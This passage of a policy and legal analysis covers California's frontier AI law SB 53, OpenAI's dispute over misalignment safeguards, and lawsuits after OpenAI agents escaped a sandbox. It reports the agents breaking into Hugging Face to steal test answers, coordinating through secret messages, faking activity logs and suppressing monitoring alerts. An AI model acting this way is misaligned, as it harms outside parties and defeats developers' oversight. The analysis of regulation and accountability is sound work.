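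SB 53 also gives California few ways to verify what companies report. It doesn't require an outside audit or empower the Office of Emergency Services to inspect companies or test their models. The office mostly receives summaries written by the companies. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

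Legislators could fix much of this without deciding which tests companies should use. They could require each framework to name a threshold, the evidence that would show a model had crossed it, and the action the company would then take. The company would still choose all three and could revise them as the science improved, but a commitment too vague to break would no longer satisfy the law. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to move in this direction, though a company might challenge rules that went beyond disclosure.

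### The federal government

These laws exist partly because Congress has not passed its own. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Capitol News Illinois). Some federal politicians have instead tried to stop the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

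Under all three laws, developers could meet some state requirements by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, officials can allow this for incident reporting. Illinois would allow it for more of its act, but only if the federal standard also required independent audits.

In October 2026 Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The states' definition of catastrophic risk has the same figures, but in SB 53 they determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose, whereas in the draft they would limit when the government could step in. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after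 a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could keep any requirements stricter than the federal ones.

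## California's law in its first year

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and a state official later said the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. By early December, no penalty under SB 53 had become public, and experts advising the governor were recommending a much stricter law.

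### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But the model was the first to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule out that it had reached the threshold and applied safeguards as a precaution.

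The Midas Project alleged that one of the required safeguards was missing. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires "safeguards against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that a High rating alone does not trigger these safeguards. OpenAI said the model must also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without human help, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

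The framework's wording favours the Midas Project. It ties the misalignment safeguards to a High rating, like the other safeguards at that level. OpenAI had to supply the condition about autonomy in a separate document published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading makes more sense as an explanation of the clause's purpose. A model that can hack but soon loses track of a long task can't do much damage on its own initiative, even if its goals conflict with its developer's. The greater danger is that a person misuses it, and OpenAI had other safeguards against that.

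Even on that reading, OpenAI's position depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and its evidence for that was thin. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Yet it credited the model in the system card with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Steady work on a long programming task may not amount to running an operation alone, but OpenAI had published no threshold outsiders could use to tell.

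OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy directly. The second assumption meant that OpenAI didn't have to apply a safeguard.

If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading might not protect it. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, which could cover OpenAI's claim that it was complying, but the exception does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court might still give a company the benefit of the doubt when its framework is unclear, which would reward companies for writing unclear frameworks. The attorney general would also have to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale, because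 the disputed clause applies to internal use rather than public release.

OpenAI could have avoided this allegation by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before the release and publishing its reason for the change. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

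The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since. The visible consequence for OpenAI was some bad press, and its explanation held up only until July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to, apparently to steal the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack.

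Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own and had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. It later let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but its terms kept them from examining how well it had responded.

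The incident reopened the dispute from February. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the agents had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston, quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026), argued that these models clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "deployment", but it would be hard to argue that the scale was small when more than a thousand agents were running.

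Several experts also thought the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but he noted that the company could argue otherwise, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws the agents exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the model was Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

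### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Besides the duty to follow a framework, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, whatever their frameworks contain. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the Hugging Face incident with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois copied. To qualify, an event must fit one of four descriptions.

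| Critical safety incident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known death or injury |
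| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the last description could apply, and the incident would have to meet every part of it.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception requirement much easier to satisfy.

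**The exception for tests.** The law's exception covers a test designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception. KQED read the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena consider **increased catastrophic risk** the hardest part to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is far less severe than one with mass casualties.

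The opposing argument is reasonable, because this part of the law requires evidence of greater risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both. It is harder to say what the risk must have increased from, because the law doesn't specify a baseline. If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that had long thought its models dangerous could claim that it had learned nothing new.

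None of this matters if both of OpenAI's models fell below the law's computing threshold. Sam McCandlish says that is why the rules did not cover the incident.

California's emergency officials thought OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as a criminal stealing an employee's password, but it is a weak answer when the company's own models carried out the attack. Snow's statement doesn't bind a court, but a developer that wants to keep a similar incident quiet can now cite it.

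The definition is also circular. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a developer must establish that its model was deceptive and that the danger has grown before it has to report to the state, yet the state needs reports to find out such things. They would instead require companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or failures of safety and security. A company could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

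Even if the law had required a report, the state would have learned little from it. The California Legislature asked for only four items: the date of the event, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public account contained more than that. The report would also have been exempt from the state's public records law. If OpenAI had filed one and otherwise stayed silent, the public would have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but might not have known that the agent was OpenAI's.

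Other incidents fell outside the law too. Mission Local lists break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, and a case in May, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

### What is known about compliance

The duty to publish a framework is the easiest to check. All five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's July index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published one, but they all did so before SB 53 took effect. The law can therefore be credited with keeping the frameworks in place and perhaps with some of their contents, as in xAI's case. No state agency has published an assessment of whether each framework adequately covers the ten required topics.

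Much less is known about what companies have sent to the state. The Office of Emergency Services has an online portal where developers can report incidents and submit their summaries of risks from internal use. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal but doesn't give the number of reports received. Under the statute, reproduced by CounselStack, the office must report to the legislature and the governor but leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

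No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, although the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The absence of penalties may mean that companies are complying, that breaches have gone unnoticed, or that investigations are still under way.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is a serious criticism because the legislature passed the law partly so the state would know more about AI companies, and seven months after it took effect, a legislator responsible for overseeing it couldn't tell whether they were obeying it.

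### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls.

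OpenAI had opposed the law's predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it. Calvin welcomed the new request but found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny". He thought it was useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous even before it is released, because the idea was still new to many of them.

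OpenAI's proposal was narrower than it sounded, because it defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face. It would not obviously cover a model that deceives its developer, disables the monitoring or breaks into the developer's own systems, even though such behaviour may be the best early warning of an attack on someone else. If OpenAI's agents had stopped after compromising the company's internal research systems, the incident might not have counted as serious.

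Darren Kimura suspects that the new rules would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. His suspicion rests on an argument that OpenAI had used against state rules a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Kimura's objection would be much stronger if California required every frontier developer to do the monitoring. If the state limited the duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most startups would be exempt, and the cost would fall on large competitors such as Meta and xAI. Either way, a selfish motive would not make the monitoring less useful. OpenAI had already begun paying for such monitoring.

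The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California had not widened the definition of a reportable incident by 18 September. That day, Newsom signed an executive order asking two state agencies how to do so. He wanted reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also asked how the state could require outside evaluations, independent checks of companies' frameworks, and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Some of these measures had been in the bill he vetoed, and the order imposed none of them on companies.

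### The November recommendations

The state published the resulting proposals on 18 November, drawn up with the help of a four-member panel of outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main ones, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds some details. They would:

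- have the state set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- require companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- require developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input
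- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development

**Baseline standards** would make the biggest change. Under SB 53 a company decides which safeguards to promise, and in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute OpenAI also got the first chance to interpret its promise. With a state standard, OpenAI could not have settled the question by explaining what it had meant. The standard would need clear wording too, and legislators or officials could get it wrong. The panel suggests drawing on national and international standards, which would save California some work but make it depend on how quickly other bodies act.

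A state power to shut models down would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion in July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A 48-hour deadline has a similar limit if it starts when the company discovers the incident. Continuous monitoring of internal tests, which OpenAI had requested, would have been more useful. Shutdown authority is better suited to a company that knows its model is dangerous but refuses to contain it because a pause would be expensive.

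**A cap on recursive self-improvement** would be the hardest to write. Anthropic has struggled to define its own threshold for automated research, and a regulator would need a measure that is harder for a company to dispute. Computing power spent on automating AI development can be measured, though a company would have some freedom in deciding which work to count. The state might do best to collect these figures for a while before setting a limit.

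None of the proposals had become law by early December. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

### Whether SB 53 produced the evidence it was meant to

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it was always meant as a first step. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That report first set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch" way to carry out the group's recommendations. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law should not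 be the last step, and that what California learns from it can inform federal policy.

On this view, the first year went roughly to plan. The state tried a modest law, events exposed its gaps, and within about four months of the Hugging Face breach California had detailed proposals for closing them. Legislators learned from the two disputes exactly which wording had failed. A stricter law written in 2024 might have focused on different dangers.

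The evidence that persuaded California to act came from outside SB 53. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it. OpenAI came forward voluntarily and chose which outsiders could investigate, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. As state officials read the law, it would not have required OpenAI to come forward. Officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries of internal risks, but the public has no way to know.

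SB 53 also makes it hard for that information to reach legislators. It explicitly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. That provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and the law restricts access to them to staff with "a specific need to know". A company must summarise "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard of thoroughness. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules give companies a reason to assess less, because a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

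A spokesperson for Newsom defended SB 53 by saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's built-in process for updates is narrow. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the definitions that the Department of Technology must review each year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in July, is not among them, so Newsom needed a separate executive order to get it reviewed.

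Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had criticised this part of the law in November 2025. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce formal standards, so that the rules could change without new legislation. Arnold and Llerena likewise want officials to have the power to investigate and limited authority to refine the reporting rules. With that authority, California could have started widening the definition of an incident in July instead of waiting for a new legislature in December.

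State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, which the state's experts are now proposing again. Nobody can know whether auditors would have caught the problem in May, when OpenAI first saw irregular activity, but they would have had a right to be there without OpenAI's permission.

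## Lawsuits and investor disclosures that give safety statements legal weight

Laws on consumer protection, nuisance and investor fraud are much older than any AI statute, and they can be used to hold a company accountable for what it has told the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on such laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A claim-by-claim summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, also lists no SB 53 claim.

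The simplest case of this kind involves a public assurance, conduct that departs from it, and people whom the assurance was likely to mislead. Suppose a developer states on its website, "We monitor all our agents during testing," but has switched the monitor off for one group of models. The state can sue over that statement even if no AI law sets a minimum level of monitoring. Without the statement, the state would have to prove that the testing itself was unfair or dangerous, which is harder.

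### California's complaint against OpenAI

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. He alleges that the company instead removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

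The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. According to Vinyas's summary, Bonta uses all three words and treats the nuisance as the unlawful practice.

Under this law, "fraudulent" covers more than ordinary fraud. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive a reasonable member of the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person relied on it. Bonta's lawyers would compare each assurance with OpenAI's records from the same period. A promise of constant oversight is a good one to challenge, because a single long unmonitored run could contradict it. OpenAI could reply that no reasonable reader takes such a promise to mean that monitoring never fails.

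Breaking an internal policy is deceptive only if the company led people to believe it was following the policy. But the policy could still be useful evidence, since it would show what precautions OpenAI thought necessary. Bonta does not specify in his introduction which internal policies he means, so they may not include the Preparedness Framework.

Bonta also makes a more unusual deception claim. He alleges that OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems through impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials, and he treats this as deception by OpenAI.

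In its unfairness claim, the state alleges that OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. The state doesn't need to identify a false statement for this claim, but the legal test is unsettled. Some California courts weigh the harm from a practice against its benefits, while others ask whether the practice violates a policy that the legislature has declared. SB 53 might help the state under the second test even if OpenAI did not violate it, because the legislature passed the law to make developers manage catastrophic risk.

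Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes an obstruction of the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people. The state must also show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused it. Bonta points to the break-ins and the continuing danger to anyone with a device connected to the internet. The break-ins are concrete harms but had few direct victims, and a court may hesitate to call a risk of future attacks a nuisance even though it affects nearly everyone.

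A group of California cities and counties used the same law against former lead paint makers, which had promoted the paint for homes despite knowing it was harmful. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. In that case, however, the paint was already on the walls of a great many homes.

### What the court could order

According to Vinyas, the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to repay money and surrender profits it gained through unfair competition, stop the unfair practices, and fix whatever is causing the nuisance.

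The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the total would be:

*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000*

This is less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But a judge could count misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. By that method, the hypothetical developer that saved $20 million a year by skipping safeguard X would lose a year's savings after 8,000 violations at $2,500 each. It is uncertain whether a court would treat visits to a web page about AI safety like brochures that a company hands to patients and doctors.

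An injunction could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a highly capable model, the company could not remove the requirement by publishing a new framework. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can cost up to $6,000 per violation, each day of continuing conduct counts separately, and a court can also punish contempt. But an order to use "adequate safeguards" would leave the parties arguing about what is adequate. Vinyas finds the state's request somewhat underspecified. Some other states have asked for more definite orders, including one that would stop OpenAI from testing or developing new models until third parties had verified its safeguards.

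Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a judge can grant before trial. OpenAI has released several generations of models in less time than a large civil case usually takes.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

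The point about other labs is a weak defence to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people. It is stronger against the unfairness and nuisance claims. If no developer knows how to contain such models reliably, OpenAI can argue that it took as much care as anyone could. The state can reply that a company that can't contain a model shouldn't test it with the safeguards off.

Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been open. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even so, his investigation seems to have brought to light the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Unlike a subpoena, a scorecard or tracker cannot compel a company to answer, and SB 53 had produced no comparable public figure.

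The suit also relies on voluntary disclosures by OpenAI. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. A court could reduce that incentive by imposing a lower penalty when a company discloses problems promptly.

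The suit came about three months after OpenAI announced the pause and extra monitoring in August, so it cannot explain them. The attorney general's investigation might have influenced later changes, but so might the bad publicity and the company's fear of another attack.

### Florida and the other plaintiffs

California was late to sue OpenAI. The table lists the main cases that use the company's safety statements or its loss of control over agents.

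| Plaintiff | Filed | Court | Defendants | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamlyn Hunt | 2025 | Federal court in Hawaii | OpenAI | Product liability, negligence, nuisance |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | State court, Highlands County | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | 29 September 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | OpenAI | California's computer crime law |
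| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | Courts in each state | OpenAI | Unfounded safety claims, misuse of children's data |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law |
| California | 16 November 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, nuisance |

Florida's case is mostly about harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and trustworthy, including for teenagers, while it encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and nuisance. Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per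 violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The claim against Altman himself has the most bearing on safety frameworks. Florida alleges that he personally directed OpenAI's safety policies and should be personally liable for the harm. A judgment against him would fall on the person with the final say over OpenAI's safeguards, rather than mainly on shareholders, as a corporate fine does. Florida would have to prove that he took part in the wrongdoing, not just that he ran the company.

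The eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits that share large identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states describe a façade that includes OpenAI's nonprofit origins, its age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Iowa's suit has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

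Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, alleges that OpenAI violated a law against entering computer systems without permission, so it doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a promise. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This rules out one defense, but LASST must still prove the other parts of its case. The computer access law covers someone who acts "knowingly", and OpenAI could argue that its staff did not know what the agents were doing. LASST alleges that staff knew agents were already out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

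The four nonprofits suing the AI companies accept the companies' warnings as true. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote executives on the chance of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that companies that believe this, and have no reliable way to control their models, must stop. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the lawsuit's aim as halting further development. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general.

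Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the state. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. The nonprofits may therefore meet it, but persuading a judge to stop five companies from developing AI would be much harder.

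### The suit over the 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, it dissolved the team in charge of that research. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, sued the company in federal court in Hawaii, where he lives. He explains the case in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

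Hunt wants a court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company restores the 20% commitment and implements "Planning for AGI and Beyond", its 2023 statement of how it would approach very advanced AI. He does not ask the court to enforce the Preparedness Framework. He describes the pledge as covering 20% of "resources", but OpenAI promised only 20% of the computing power it had in 2023. Its computing power has grown enormously since then, so that amount is now a much smaller share of the total.

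Hunt's four claims are for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and nuisance. None is for breaking a promise, but the broken pledge serves as evidence that OpenAI knew what safety required. There is probably no claim for breaking the pledge itself because a pledge to the public is rarely a contract, and the public gave OpenAI nothing in return. A researcher who had turned down another job because OpenAI promised the computing power would have a better argument, since courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed by relying on it.

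OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The court had not ruled when Hunt wrote about it. The defence is doubtful against ordinary product-defect claims, which judges decide all the time, but more plausible against a request that a judge set a company's research budget. Hunt also has to show a concrete injury of his own to stay in federal court, and general fear of future AI may not be enough.

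### Letters and federal inquiries

Officials can pressure companies without suing them. In December 2025, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked for outside audits, procedures for reporting incidents, and freedom for independent testers to publish without the company's approval. The letter had no legal force, but it warned that such conduct might already violate state law. Companies that received it will find it harder to argue in court that they didn't know of the danger.

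The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children, and how they enforce their own rules. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone, so the companies had to answer even if nobody had evidence of a breach. These studies normally lead to a report, but the commission can use what it learns in a later case.

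The FTC had also been investigating OpenAI since 2023 over its handling of data and possible harm to consumers. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception offence. Instead it obtains an order, and the company then faces penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Both inquiries concern consumer products, so they could cover a false claim about a chatbot's safeguards more easily than a lapse in internal testing.

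### Conditions on OpenAI's recapitalisation

California and Delaware had a stronger bargaining position in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Investors wanted the change, and according to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the two states' attorneys general could have gone to court to block the plan.

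They chose not to oppose it in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
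- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

These promises are harder to abandon than a safety framework because OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court. They also limit the chief executive's power, since the committee can block a release. But they don't specify when the committee must block one, so it could approve every release without breaking the promises. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

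Bonta named the foundation as a defendant in November, but the claims that Vinyas lists don't include a breach of these conditions. To claim a breach, he would need evidence of how directors reached their decisions, for example that they considered revenue when they judged a safety question.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, that describes its business and risks. Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, filed on 10 November 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

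Once a registration statement takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue over any untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue over an omission that makes the document misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company lied deliberately. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

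Suppose an S-1 states, "We do not release a model until it has the safeguards our policy requires," but the company has already released one without safeguard X. The shares sell for $100 and fall to $70 when the truth comes out. If investors bought 50 million of them, their claim could be worth:

*($100 − $70) × 50 million = $1.5 billion*

In this invented example, the damages are 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, though the company could reduce them by proving that something else caused part of the fall in its share price. Investors have recovered large sums over safety statements in real cases. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

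The threat of a lawsuit may do more good before the shares go on sale than after. Directors and banks need a record showing that they checked the offering document, so their lawyers have a reason to ask for evidence that a given safeguard exists. Few other mechanisms give people outside the safety team a financial reason to ask for this evidence before something goes wrong.

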